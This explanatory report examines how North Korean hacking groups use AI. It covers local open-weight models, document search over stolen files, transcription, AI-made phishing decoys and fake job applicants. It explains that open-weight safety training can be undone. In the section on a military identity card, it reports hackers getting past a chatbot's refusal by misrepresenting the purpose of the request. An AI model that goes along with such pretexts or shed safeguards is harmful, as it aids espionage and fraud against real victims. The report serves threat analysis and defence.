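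The absence of emoji is often weak evidence that a person wrote the code. Attackers commonly run their malware through an obfuscator, a tool that scrambles code to make it harder to read and strips out the comments. After that, AI-written and human-written programs look much more alike.

### Why AI-written code is weak evidence of skill

AI-written malware is weaker evidence of an amateur than it used to be. When few programmers used AI, a person who relied on it might have been unable to do the job alone. Now that ordinary programmers use it too, experts and beginners can leave the same traces. If 80% of unskilled hackers and 70% of skilled ones used AI (again, invented numbers), learning that a hacker had used it would raise the probability that they were unskilled from 50% to only 53%.

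Investigators are also more likely to detect AI use when the hacker is careless. A skilled programmer can delete the emoji and rewrite the comments in a few minutes, and the code may then pass as human-written. The known cases of AI-written malware therefore probably make hackers who use AI look less competent than they are on average.

The code's behaviour is a better guide to a developer's skill than signs that AI wrote it. Hutchins argues that language models tend to reproduce well-documented techniques, which security products are more likely to recognise, unless a skilled developer steers them away from these. Malware that avoids such techniques therefore suggests some expertise, even if a model wrote every line. In Kimsuky's case, the beginners' tutorials and elementary questions that Genians found are better evidence of limited skill than any sign of AI in the group's code. Securelist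 also describes Kimsuky as less technically proficient than other Korean-speaking hacking groups.

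## What can a hacking group do with a language model on its own machine?

A hacking group can use a local model for most of what people do with ChatGPT, such as translating, summarising and writing code, without an AI company seeing any of it. But the model will be weaker, and how much weaker depends mainly on the group's hardware.

### Where a request goes

A hosted chatbot runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can log every request and answer. The provider can also train the model to refuse harmful requests and run separate programs, called classifiers, that block suspicious ones.

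To run a local model, the user downloads the model's parameter file once, and a model runner loads it into memory. The runner splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model predicts one new token at a time until the answer is complete. Other programs can also send requests to the runner, and Genians notes that Ollama is easy to connect to other software. After the download, none of this needs an internet connection.

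The developer of an open-weight model therefore gives up most of its safeguards by releasing it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explained why in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Monitoring, classifiers and bans only work for a company that controls access to the model. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but people who have the parameters can often undo that training easily. The developer also can't recall the copies. When AISI tested two leading open-weight models on hacking tasks, their safeguards barely hindered the work.

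Running a model locally keeps AI companies from seeing a group's requests, but anyone who gets access to the machine can still find them. The program that runs the model leaves files on the disk, and files like these exposed Kimsuky.

A group without powerful hardware can pay one of the many companies that host open-weight models. But the company can then log the group's requests and close its account, as OpenAI can with ChatGPT.

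### How much memory a model needs

The main hardware limit is memory, because the runner has to load all of the model's parameters. The calculation is simple:

memory for the parameters = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers often publish a model's parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take up two bytes each, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 GB. Users can shrink it to 4 GB by rounding each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte. This is called quantisation, and it usually makes the model's answers slightly worse.

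| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware for the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | A good laptop, or a gaming graphics card with 8 GB |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB | A gaming card with 24 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | Two such cards, or one workstation card with 48 GB |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | At least 18 data-centre chips with 80 GB each |

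The third size is slightly too big for a single RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, which has 32 GB. The last is the size of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, according to the investor Tunguz. A runner can also keep a model in a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper, but the model runs much more slowly.

The runner also needs working memory, mostly to store intermediate results for every token in the conversation. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, these take about 1 GB for every 8,000 tokens, so a long report of 32,000 tokens would need about as much memory as the 4-bit model.

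Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion. This makes it faster, but the computer still has to hold all 235 billion, which takes about 118 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

A small espionage team could easily afford the first two rows of the table. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) ran two 32-billion-parameter models at 4 bits on one RTX 4090, a gaming card. The last row requires a rack of equipment costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. A state could buy or rent one but might not give it to a team that is still reading beginners' tutorials.

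### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight models are several months behind the best hosted ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on hacking tasks as hosted models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An October 2026 estimate in *Open-weight models*, a page of findings by the research group Epoch AI, puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Epoch AI found that the gap in general ability averaged four months from January to May 2026.

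These figures may be too low. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, so private tests, whose questions are kept secret, are a fairer comparison. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones.

Being a few months behind can also make a big difference when hosted models are improving quickly. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest American hosted models. In one AISI test, models attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11, even though the network had no active defenders.

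All these comparisons use the largest open-weight models. A group with one gaming card is further behind, though estimates of how far differ a lot. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on such a card matched the leading models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. In a talk written up by AI Engineer (2026), a conference for developers, Ahmad Osman forecast that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in late 2027. Since GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, this implies a lag of about two years. Osman called the forecast conservative, so the true lag is probably between the two estimates.

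Still, a model that is a year or two old can be very useful. In 2024, people were already using hosted models to translate, summarise and write short programs, and a spying group has plenty of this work. The lag matters more for difficult technical tasks, but even there the largest open-weight models can now carry out serious attacks. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes from six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. This cost about $1,000 per release.

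### How document search works

A language model can only read a limited amount of text at once, and it knows nothing about a private document unless someone gives it the text. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the method behind GPT4All's LocalDocs feature, gets around this in five steps:

1. A program splits the documents into passages, typically of a few hundred words each.
2. A small model, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Its training makes passages with similar meanings point in similar directions.
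3. When the user asks a question, the same embedding model turns the question into a vector.
4. The program compares this vector with the vector of every passage and ranks the passages by similarity.
5. The program gives the question and the best few passages to a language model, which writes the answer.

The usual measure in the fourth step is cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a passage vector p, the formula is:

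cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

To get q · p, the program multiplies the first numbers of the two vectors together, then the second numbers and so on, and adds the results. The length |q| is the square root of the sum of the squares of q's numbers. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A similarity of 0 suggests that the texts are unrelated.

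Suppose that an office worker asks, "How many days of leave can I carry over to next year?" Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses invented ones with only two. The question's vector is (4, 3), which has a length of 5. The office has four short documents:

| Document | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Leave policy: "Staff may carry over up to five days of unused leave." | (12, 5) | 0.97 |
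| Leave form: "Ask your manager to approve leave two weeks ahead." | (5, 12) | 0.86 |
| Meeting minutes: "The limit in section 4 goes up to eight from January." | (0, 5) | 0.60 |
| Printer manual: "Replace the toner when the red light comes on." | (−3, 4) | 0.00 |

For the leave policy, the calculation is (4 × 12 + 3 × 5) / (5 × 13) = 63/65, or about 0.97.

If the program gives the model only the two top-ranked documents, the leave policy and the leave form, the model will answer "five days". That is wrong, because the minutes raised the limit to eight, but they ranked third because they never mention leave. A better language model would have made the same mistake without the minutes. The program could include more passages, but this takes more memory and adds irrelevant text that can lead to mistakes.

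### Sorting stolen documents

One future use that Genians foresees is sorting stolen files with document search, although The Next Web reported that the group already does this.

The idea makes sense because hackers can steal files much faster than analysts can read them. Suppose that 500 out of 100,000 stolen files are valuable, and the analysts have time to read 2,000. If they choose at random, they will find about 10 of the valuable ones. If a model's ranking puts 60% of the valuable files among the top 2,000, they will find 300. (All of these numbers are invented.)

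However, analysts can already do better than choosing files at random by looking at file names and folders and searching for keywords, such as a minister's name or a weapon's designation. Keyword search is fast, needs no language model and finds every exact match. RAG is more useful when an analyst can't predict the wording, or when the files are in a language the analyst reads badly. RAG is therefore likely to improve on these methods, but by much less than the jump from 10 to 300.

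RAG also answers each question from only a few passages, so it can't reliably list every important file or show that a collection contains nothing on a subject. To sort the whole collection, the group would have to run a model over every file. If the model took ten seconds per file, one machine would need more than eleven days to process 100,000 files, though a state espionage group could probably wait that long.

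The model may also misread a passage or invent an answer. Jung and Choi tested four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, giving them Korean questions and the passages that contained the answers. The models gave exactly the expected answer only 57% to 78% of the time. These scores overstate the problem, because some of the other answers were partly right and the models were two to three years old by late 2026. But the test left out the search step, and a real system would sometimes fail to find the right passage.

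North Korean operators may also get worse answers if they write questions in their own variety of Korean. In *North or South?*, Park, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 recent models the same science and mathematics questions in English, South Korean and North Korean. They switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the scores were low. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that needs 35 GB at 4 bits, got 20% right in English, 17% in South Korean and 14% in North Korean. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about equally well in all three, at 54% or 55%. Translating questions into English, as Kimsuky does, would therefore probably help more with a local model like Llama than with ChatGPT.

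The models did much worse on specialised knowledge about North Korea, such as the official terms in its textbooks. This is unlikely to hinder hackers who grew up there and steal mostly foreign documents.

Analysts can catch an invented answer by opening the file the model cites, but they have no similar way to notice a valuable file that the search missed. A miss can mean that a spying group never learns what it has stolen, while false alarms mainly waste its time.

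### Transcribing stolen recordings

Transcription would be the easiest to start of the uses that Genians foresees. The large version of the transcription model Whisper has about 1.55 billion parameters, which take up roughly 3 GB even at 16 bits. Zolkepli (2026) notes in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that it runs on a laptop and covers 99 languages.

Whisper has two parts. An encoder converts up to 30 seconds of sound into numbers, and a decoder, which is a kind of language model, writes the text that best fits them. If the speech is unclear, the decoder relies more on which words usually follow each other, and often writes a fluent sentence that nobody said.

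Whisper transcribes clear Korean speech accurately. *BuzzASR* (2026) measured a character error rate of 5.72% on speech that was mostly sentences read aloud. Newer systems are more accurate. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) gives an error rate of 0.73% on one collection of read Korean sentences, down from 3.09% for the system's previous version.

But people on phone calls and in meetings interrupt each other, mumble and sit far from the microphone. *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (Picheny, 2026) tested Whisper on YouTube videos in seven languages, including Korean, and found that it got about 30% of words wrong on average (characters for Japanese and Mandarin). Word error rates are higher than character error rates for the same transcript, since one wrong character makes the whole word wrong, but most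 of the difference probably comes from the harder audio. Earlier research that Picheny cites suggests that summaries and question answering still work with error rates up to a limit somewhere between 5% and 34%, so these transcripts are borderline for those uses.

Picheny cut the error rate to about 22% by training Whisper further on similar videos, including 54 hours of Korean. A hacking group could do the same, but it would need many hours of similar recordings with correct transcripts.

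Background noise adds to Whisper's errors. Jung and Choi mixed noise into computer-generated Korean speech. Whisper got about 3% of characters wrong without noise, 11% when the noise was as loud as the speech, and 50% when it was much louder.

Even one wrong character can change the meaning of a Korean sentence, because many Korean words are built from single syllables that each carry a meaning. In one example, Whisper transcribed a question about the Qing dynasty's calendar as one about the "first dynasty". When exactly one character was wrong, a 7-billion-parameter model matched the expected answer 53% of the time, compared with 73% when it had the correct text of every question. These figures are only a rough guide to how a model would handle a stolen recording, where the errors would be in the evidence instead of the question.

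Whisper also invents words when nobody is speaking. When Zolkepli tested it on clips without speech, it wrote words for 62% of the silent ones and 97% of those with music. An invented sentence might make an official appear to agree to something that nobody had discussed. Such errors are much rarer in normal recordings, and appeared in about 3% of clips from real meetings with distant microphones. Using software to remove the silent parts before transcription also helps.

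These errors would matter less if the group used the transcripts as an index to the recordings. An analyst could search for a name, find the right minute of a long recording and listen to the original. Whisper would only have to transcribe the name correctly, but names are the kind of word a language model is likely to guess wrong.

### Building AI into the group's own tools

If Kimsuky builds AI into its own programs, as Genians expects, the AI could run on the group's server or on the victim's computer.

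The server is the more practical choice. A program there could take each new batch of stolen files, transcribe the audio, translate foreign documents, and give an analyst a short summary with the most promising files listed first. Victims and their security software would see nothing unusual, because the AI would run only after the theft.

Running a model on the victim's computer is much harder. Even a 4-bit model with 8 billion parameters is a 4 GB download, and running it would slow down an ordinary office machine enough for the user to notice. A much smaller model would be easier to hide but would make more mistakes. The malware could instead send its requests to a hosted model, but the AI company could then log them and close the account.

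When a program chains several of these steps, their errors compound. Suppose a transcript preserves an important remark 90% of the time, the search finds it 80% of the time, and the model reports it correctly 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the remark reaches the analyst in only 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58%, of cases. An AI agent has the same problem over a longer chain, and may also act on a mistake before anyone checks it.

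## How is AI used to make phishing documents?

In Operation GitPower, Kimsuky used AI to make its decoy documents, but its way in was much the same as in earlier years. Genians describes roughly these steps:

1. The victim receives a ZIP archive, usually by e-mail. The message may concern a speaker's fee, a press article to review or an urgent embassy matter.
2. The archive contains a Windows shortcut with the name and icon of a document. When the victim opens it, the shortcut runs a hidden script.
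3. The script downloads a decoy document from GitHub and opens it.
4. The script also creates a hidden scheduled task, which first runs about five minutes later and then fetches instructions from GitHub every half hour.
5. Further scripts record the computer's network address, system details and running programs, and upload them to GitHub.
6. The attackers can then install AsyncRAT, the remote-control program, which they keep on GitHub as encrypted files disguised as pictures.

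AI enters at the third step. Genians doesn't report that a model wrote the e-mails.

Genians writes that polished documents induce people to run the malicious files, but in this chain the victim sees the document only after running the shortcut. The e-mail and file name must therefore persuade the victim to run it. A better decoy can help only after that, when a victim who sees the expected document has no reason to call the IT department.

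Kimsuky also phishes without AI. IntelFusions' *Fake seafood order hides North Korean spy script* (2026) recounts a case that AhnLab published in September, in which a shortcut file was disguised as a request to review a Seoul hotel's seafood purchases. The shortcut opened an ordinary Korean document and scheduled a task to run about every 14 minutes. Enki White Hat's *Inside Kimsuky's Abuse of Legitimate Remote Control Tools Across Northeast Asia* describes similar shortcuts and scheduled tasks in attacks on South Korean and Japanese targets in the first half of 2026.

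A language model might be more useful for the correspondence. In attacks on Ukrainian foreign-policy experts, Kimsuky sent conference invitations and requests for help with analysis to get replies, according to Genians' *Kimsuky’s Operation GitPower Targeting Ukraine Behind the Front Lines of Russia’s War*. An operator with poor English could use a model to keep such an exchange going.

### Did AI make the early decoys?

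Kimsuky used to reuse documents stolen in earlier attacks. A genuine document is convincing, but the group needs one that suits the next victim. Genians believes AI was used to make decoys from 2026 on subjects such as cryptocurrency, investment and game development.

Two of these are PDFs in English. Their metadata (hidden data about how a file was made) lists the author as "python-docx" and the creator as the Chinese version of WPS Office's word processor. Python-docx is a free library for creating Word files with code, so a script probably produced each document and WPS converted it to a PDF.

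The timestamps also suggest that an automated job scheduled for 5 a.m. exported the files. One file dates from 5:00:04 a.m. on 11 March 2026 and the other from 5:00:44 a.m. on 24 March. If somebody had exported both by hand, at random moments in an eight-hour working day, the chance of both exports falling in the same minute of the day would be 1 in 480.

None of this shows who wrote the text. Chatbots often use python-docx when a user asks for a Word file, but programmers also use it to fill in forms automatically. Genians also notes that each file's creation and modification times match, but that is normal for a PDF that nobody has edited since exporting it.

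A third decoy, an investment guide from July 2026, has emoji in its headings and a uniform layout that resembles the default templates of AI document services. Emoji are rare in financial documents. But the hackers were imitating material from a South Korean company that sells AI-powered investment strategies, and that company may well use such a service itself, so the emoji could come from the company's own material.

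Taken together, these clues make a language model likely. But a script and a copied template could have left all of them.

### The decoys that named an AI tool

Much better evidence came a month later. Genians' *Kimsuky Uses the AI Agent 'opencode' to Create Decoys* (2026) examined 13 malicious shortcuts from 11 to 19 August, most disguised as routine financial paperwork such as insurance bills and interest notices. The firm downloaded 29 decoys from the attackers' GitHub accounts, but only 11 were different documents, and the rest were copies under other names.

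| Program named in the metadata | Documents | Evidence of AI |
|---|---|---|
| opencode | 4 | The program is an AI tool, and the text contains unfilled placeholders |
| Chrome, running without a window | 4 | Near-identical wording, all made within about 18 minutes |
| Microsoft Excel | 2 | Little; both made within about two minutes |
| Adobe Illustrator | 1 | None; possibly a copy of a genuine insurance form |

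Opencode is an open-source coding agent that writes code and creates files from a user's description of the task. Anyone can edit a PDF's metadata, but Kimsuky would gain little by falsely crediting an AI tool. The text also suggests that AI was used. One document offers companies loans of up to 100 million won at 2.0% a year, followed by the Korean for "(placeholder)". Such notes appear as many as nine times. Language models often insert placeholders for missing facts, and a person who had written the document would probably have noticed them before sending it.

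All four opencode files have the same timestamp, exactly noon in Korea on 16 August. Genians takes this as a sign that the attackers made them in one batch. They probably did, but the program may have written a fixed time into each file, since four files are unlikely to have been finished in the same second, exactly on the hour.

According to The Korea Times' *NK hacking group Kimsuky used AI coding agents to create decoys* (2026), this was the first time Genians had seen signs of Kimsuky using a coding agent in its attacks. The finding doesn't show that the group made the decoys with the local models on its server, because opencode works with many hosted and local models.

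The evidence that AI was used for the four Chrome documents is weaker. Programs other than AI tools also often use Chrome without a window to turn web pages into PDFs. Some of the documents share more than 80% of their text, with "interest" in one where another has "insurance premium". Genians considers this typical of AI mass production, but it is at least as typical of a template, because a person could write one notice and have a script swap the subject. AI may have written the template, but nothing in the files shows that it did.

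Genians also concludes that the group is improving its methods, since the Chrome documents look more professional than the opencode ones. But the Chrome documents have timestamps more than five days earlier, so if the dates are right, the cruder documents came later.

The attackers were careless in other ways. Three of the 13 shortcuts lacked the instruction to download a decoy, so the victim saw a file that contained only the word "error". The malware still installed itself, so the attack depended little on the document. The name of one of the three shortcuts misspelled the Korean word for "renewal". A person probably typed it, because a language model would rarely make that mistake.

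The output was also modest, at 11 short notices that a competent clerk could write in a few days. AI saved Kimsuky some work here, but it didn't let the group do anything it couldn't already do.

### A military identity card and a hundred PDFs

In July 2025 Kimsuky sent a South Korean defence-related institution a malware-laden e-mail disguised as correspondence about identity cards for military-affiliated officials. According to The Korea Times' *N. Korea-backed hacking group uses AI deepfake to target S. Korean institutions*, Genians presumed that a generative AI model had made the picture of a card used in the attack. Services such as ChatGPT normally refuse to copy government identity documents, but the hackers apparently got around this by misrepresenting the picture's purpose.

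People could forge such pictures with photo-editing software long before generative AI. The model let operators without editing skills do it, and probably made it faster for those who had them.

Microsoft attributes more than 100 PDF lures from August and September 2026 to Onyx Sleet. The group used them for high-volume phishing against South Korean users, according to IntelFusions. It produced dozens within minutes, which is only weak evidence of AI. The lures also contained details specific to their targets, but how strongly this suggests AI depends on what the details were. A template can fill in names and employers, whereas a paragraph about each person's work would require a model or a lot of manual writing.

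Like Kimsuky's August decoys, the Onyx Sleet lures include PDFs made in batches that month for South Korean victims. Microsoft and Genians group intrusions differently, so some of the same activity could appear under both names. If so, the two reports are not fully independent evidence.

### Which warning signs disappear?

Genians says generative AI is making it harder to spot a malicious document by its unnatural language, poor formatting or spelling errors. North Korean hackers write Korean fluently, but a South Korean reader would notice their northern spellings, which a model trained mostly on South Korean text will normally avoid. AI can also write better English than a hacker who relies on word-for-word translation.

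Repeated files may also become a less useful sign of phishing. Security products recognise a known file by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so an attacker who generates a new document for every victim can avoid a list of known files. Microsoft considers Onyx Sleet's lures harder to block for this reason. Kimsuky hasn't used AI this way. It mostly renamed its 11 documents, which didn't change their hashes, so Genians could recognise the copies.

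Other signs remain because they come from the method of infection. The victim still has to open an archive and run a shortcut. Windows normally hides the ".lnk" at the end of a shortcut's name, so a file called "report.pdf.lnk" looks like a PDF. Its properties still identify it as a shortcut. In one GitPower attack, the hackers added text that described the file as a 2.84 KB Korean document, but it was actually about 304 KB.

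People who receive a premium notice from an insurer they don't use have reason to be suspicious, even if AI has made the letter fluent. Opening a document also shouldn't start PowerShell or create a scheduled task, no matter how genuine the document looks, so Genians recommends monitoring what programs do.

Phishing documents made with AI have a few telltale signs of their own, such as leftover placeholders and the name of a coding agent in the metadata. These signs will help identify the documents only while the attackers are careless, since removing them takes a minute.

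### Do people fall for AI-written phishing?

Researchers have tested AI-written e-mails on people much more than decoy documents. The best-known result comes from Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025*, which reported that 54% of recipients clicked on AI-automated phishing e-mails, 4.5 times the 12% who clicked on standard ones.

Both percentages match an experiment with 101 participants, which is almost certainly where Microsoft got them. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) first reported the experiment. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gives the same click rates. Some participants received a tailored e-mail from the researchers' tool, which searched for information about them and built a profile of each. Others received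 e-mails from human experts, from AI with human help, or from an arbitrary collection of ordinary phishing messages.

| Type of e-mail | Participants who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing (the control group) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated with AI | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

The experiment was small. If the four groups were about the same size, each had some 25 people, so 54% was about 14 people and 12% was three. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, but the ratio of 4.5 is very imprecise: these numbers give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 14.

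More fundamentally, Microsoft's comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of tailoring, because the AI e-mails were tailored to each recipient and the control e-mails weren't. The human experts' e-mails got the same click rate as the automated ones, which suggests that tailoring caused most of the increase in clicks over the control e-mails.

A far larger experiment gives a more reliable estimate of how well automated tailoring works. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-personalised phishing on about 7,700 people. They were employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, according to Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026). The researchers started with only each person's e-mail address and used it to search the web for personal information.

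The security-training company Phishing Tackle reported that the personalised messages got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost roughly three US cents each. At that price, writing to all 7,700 people would cost about $230. That ratio is well within the range consistent with the smaller experiment and is a better figure to quote than 4.5, but, like 4.5, it compares tailored messages with untailored ones.

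*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a study of phishing e-mails involving 9,000 people at a large university. The e-mails appeared to come from inside the university, and those written by a language model worked as well as those written by communications professionals.

More personal detail doesn't always help phishing e-mails. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the US to judge e-mails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. The participants knew the messages were simulated phishing. The least detailed version mentioned only the workplace, while the most detailed could also use the person's name, job title and duties, a colleague's name and a shared project.

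The odds that a participant would say they'd open the link rose by 28% with each of the three increases in detail, roughly doubling from the least to the most detailed version. The messages' average score for convincingness rose much less, by 2.4 points out of 100 per level. Participants became suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, or when a colleague wouldn't normally raise the matter by e-mail. This matters for automated attacks, because the tool that Heiding and colleagues tested built an accurate profile in only 88% of cases. But these are survey answers, and people may behave differently when they receive a real message.

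Kimsuky was tailoring its messages long before it had language models, so the comparison with human experts is more relevant to it than Microsoft's figure of 4.5. By that comparison, AI doesn't get a skilled writer more clicks. It does make tailored messages less work to produce, and it helps operators who write badly in the victim's language.

Cheaper messages help a group that writes to thousands of people, as Onyx Sleet apparently did, more than one that targets a few hundred diplomats and academics. Participants in these experiments only had to click a link, whereas a GitPower victim has to open an archive and run the file inside, so the click rates don't show how many people would be infected.

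## How is AI used to pose as recruiters and job applicants?

Hiring offers more opportunities for deception than a single phishing e-mail, because applicants expect strangers to contact them and send them files, and employers expect to give new employees a laptop and a password. Some North Korean hackers pose as employers to infect applicants' computers. Thousands of other North Koreans pose as applicants and earn wages from foreign companies. Both kinds of fraud depend on invented people with convincing careers, faces and writing styles, which generative AI makes much easier to produce.

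### Hackers posing as employers

Between 8 and 12 June 2026, Jade Sleet posed as three companies. It first approached people in cybersecurity, AI, blockchain and recruitment as a blockchain-intelligence firm with AI-powered products, then did the same under two other company names. According to IntelFusions, each company had its own web addresses and social media profiles, and its supposed staff showed knowledge of the industry. Microsoft concluded from the speed and breadth of the campaign that the group was using generative AI to learn about its targets and contact more of them.

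Speed is weak evidence of AI use here, as it was for Onyx Sleet's lures. Three people with a website template could each set up a company in a few days, and Jade Sleet may have started preparing long before it contacted anyone. Knowledge of the industry is slightly better evidence, because a template can't supply it, but a group that has robbed cryptocurrency firms for years would know a lot about blockchain anyway.

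Diamond Sleet invented telecom companies and created matching staff profiles. IntelFusions lists this among Microsoft's examples of AI use but doesn't explain what the AI did. The evidence is more direct for Coral Sleet, because Microsoft reports that the group used AI agents to create fake company websites.

The best figures on victims are for a campaign called WaterPlum, or Contagious Interview, in which the hackers pose as AI or blockchain companies and have applicants download infected files during the interview process. Japan, the US, Australia and Germany described the campaign in a joint advisory on 18 September 2026 (National Police Agency of Japan, *北朝鮮サイバー攻撃グループ「WaterPlum」(ウォータープラム)及び北朝鮮IT労働者に関する我が国、米国、豪州及びドイツによるパブリック・アトリビューションについて*, 2026). *North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries* (Greig, 2026) reported that the hackers infected at least 30,000 devices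 between December 2025 and July 2026, and stole money or login details from about 7,000 cryptocurrency wallets.

IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns US IT Workers as North Korean Hackers 'WaterPlum' Use AI* (2026) puts the hackers' takings at $10.71 million, or about $1,530 per wallet and $360 per infected device. Because each victim yields so little, the hackers can't justify spending hours on every approach. A tool that writes plausible messages at almost no cost is therefore more useful to them than to thieves who rob a whole exchange at once.

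### How the remote IT workers get and keep their jobs

The remote IT workers get hired and usually do the work. According to Microsoft's June 2025 report *Jasper Sleet*, most of them live in North Korea, China or Russia. Besides earning wages, some steal source code or trade secrets, or threaten to publish their employer's data unless it pays them.

Much of what Microsoft knows about the workers' use of AI comes from their own files. In October 2024, it found a public online repository with photographs of suspected workers, some of which they had altered with AI. The repository also held their résumés, guides to identity theft and to bidding for freelance work, and a sheet for tracking jobs and pay.

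A worker first needs an identity. Some steal one, others rent one from a willing person or use services that forge papers. Jasper Sleet has asked language models for plausible e-mail address formats and for lists of names that suit a particular nationality. Microsoft gives the example of a request for 100 Greek names. Asking a model for names saves a few minutes at most, since many websites list common names by country. A model also can't supply a real person's national identification number, which the worker may need to pass a background check.

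AI saves more time on reading job adverts and writing résumés, because the workers repeat these steps for each application. They give a model job adverts, and it picks out the skills the employer wants. CyberScoop's *Microsoft warns North Korean threat groups are scaling up fake worker schemes* names Upwork as one source of these adverts. The workers then use AI to write a matching résumé and cover letter, and to fill a portfolio with invented past projects. Microsoft noticed that the résumés became more polished over time and lost their grammatical errors.

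One cluster of workers used 22 fabricated identities to apply to more than 1,100 companies between late 2024 and early 2025, according to The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026). If a tailored application takes 30 minutes by hand and five minutes with AI (both numbers are guesses), 1,100 applications would take 550 hours by hand or about 92 hours with AI.

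The workers use an AI program called Faceswap to put their own faces into stolen identity documents and to turn casual pictures into professional portraits. Microsoft found the same portrait, with different backgrounds, on résumés for supposedly different people. The workers also tend to reuse names. A recruiter who compares applications can notice both.

Before an interview, the workers rehearse from scripts, which include a reason they have to work remotely. IntelFusions reports that they also use AI to prepare answers, and that some used ChatGPT to pass interviews. Some disguise their voices, and others have a helper attend in their place.

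Once hired, the workers use AI much as their colleagues do, to translate messages, draft e-mail replies, look up answers to technical questions and generate code. AI also helps them keep a consistent tone, which matters when one person plays several employees or several people share one identity.

Some employers told Microsoft that the North Korean workers had been among their most talented staff. AI may help a good programmer mainly by making it possible to hold more jobs at once.

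Microsoft pointed out on its podcast that the workers don't need to trick a model into breaking its rules, because the model was designed to write things like cover letters. Honest applicants with poor English make the same requests, so an AI company can't stop the scheme by refusing those requests and has to work out who is behind the account.

### What still needs people

When an American company hires a remote worker, it usually sends a laptop to an American address, so the North Koreans need a helper in the United States to receive it. The helper plugs it in at home, sometimes alongside many others in what investigators call a laptop farm, and the worker controls it from abroad. Some workers use ordinary remote-access software. Others have the helper attach a small device, such as a PiKVM, which sends the laptop's screen over the internet and passes back the worker's typing. Either way,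 the employer sees a laptop that appears to be in the United States.

Helpers also lend their bank accounts, buy SIM cards, help false identities pass background checks and attend in-person meetings. Microsoft found adverts in which Jasper Sleet presented this role as an easy way to get a tech job. The FBI warned in July 2025 that Americans were helping both knowingly and unknowingly, according to WaterISAC's *FBI PSA* (2025).

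The need for helpers limits how much AI can expand the scheme. Microsoft argued on the podcast that AI had completely removed the delay of building believable identities, so the workers were limited only by the hours they had to apply for jobs. But more applications lead to more wages only if somebody can host the laptops.

As an invented example, suppose a team sends 200 applications a week and gets one job for every 100. It then needs helpers to house two new laptops a week. With AI, it sends 600 applications a week and gets six offers. If its helpers can take only three laptops a week, the team gains one extra job a week instead of four. Helpers are also hard to replace because, unlike the workers, they live where the police can arrest them.

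### How big is the scheme?

Microsoft estimates that there are thousands of North Korean workers and says, citing the US government, that more than 300 US companies unknowingly employed them between 2020 and 2022, including several in the Fortune 500. That count closely resembles the figure from a single prosecution. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm from her home in Arizona, to 102 months in prison. The Justice Department said her scheme had placed workers at 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. If most of the 300 companies come from her case, the true number of employers is probably much higher.

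In a January 2025 indictment, US prosecutors accused two North Koreans and three helpers of fraudulently obtaining work at 64 or more US companies between 2018 and 2024. Ten of the companies paid at least $866,255, an average of about $87,000 each. At that rate, the estimate of nearly $800 million in wages for 2024 would require more than 9,000 jobs. Thousands of workers could hold that many jobs if some held several, but investigators would then have publicly identified only a small share of the employers. The ten companies may have paid less than is typical, in which case fewer jobs would be needed.

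Counts of blocked accounts are harder to interpret. By June 2025 Microsoft had suspended 3,000 Outlook and Hotmail accounts created by the workers, but one worker can create many accounts. Agarwal and Jamodkar (2025), in *Microsoft Defender Experts Disrupt Jasper Sleet’s Insider Access Campaign*, reported that Microsoft had protected more than 40 organisations and sent over 200 warnings. One clue in that case was that a single device approved the logins of several supposed employees at the same company. These numbers partly reflect how hard Microsoft looked, so a rise in them wouldn't necessarily mean the scheme had grown.

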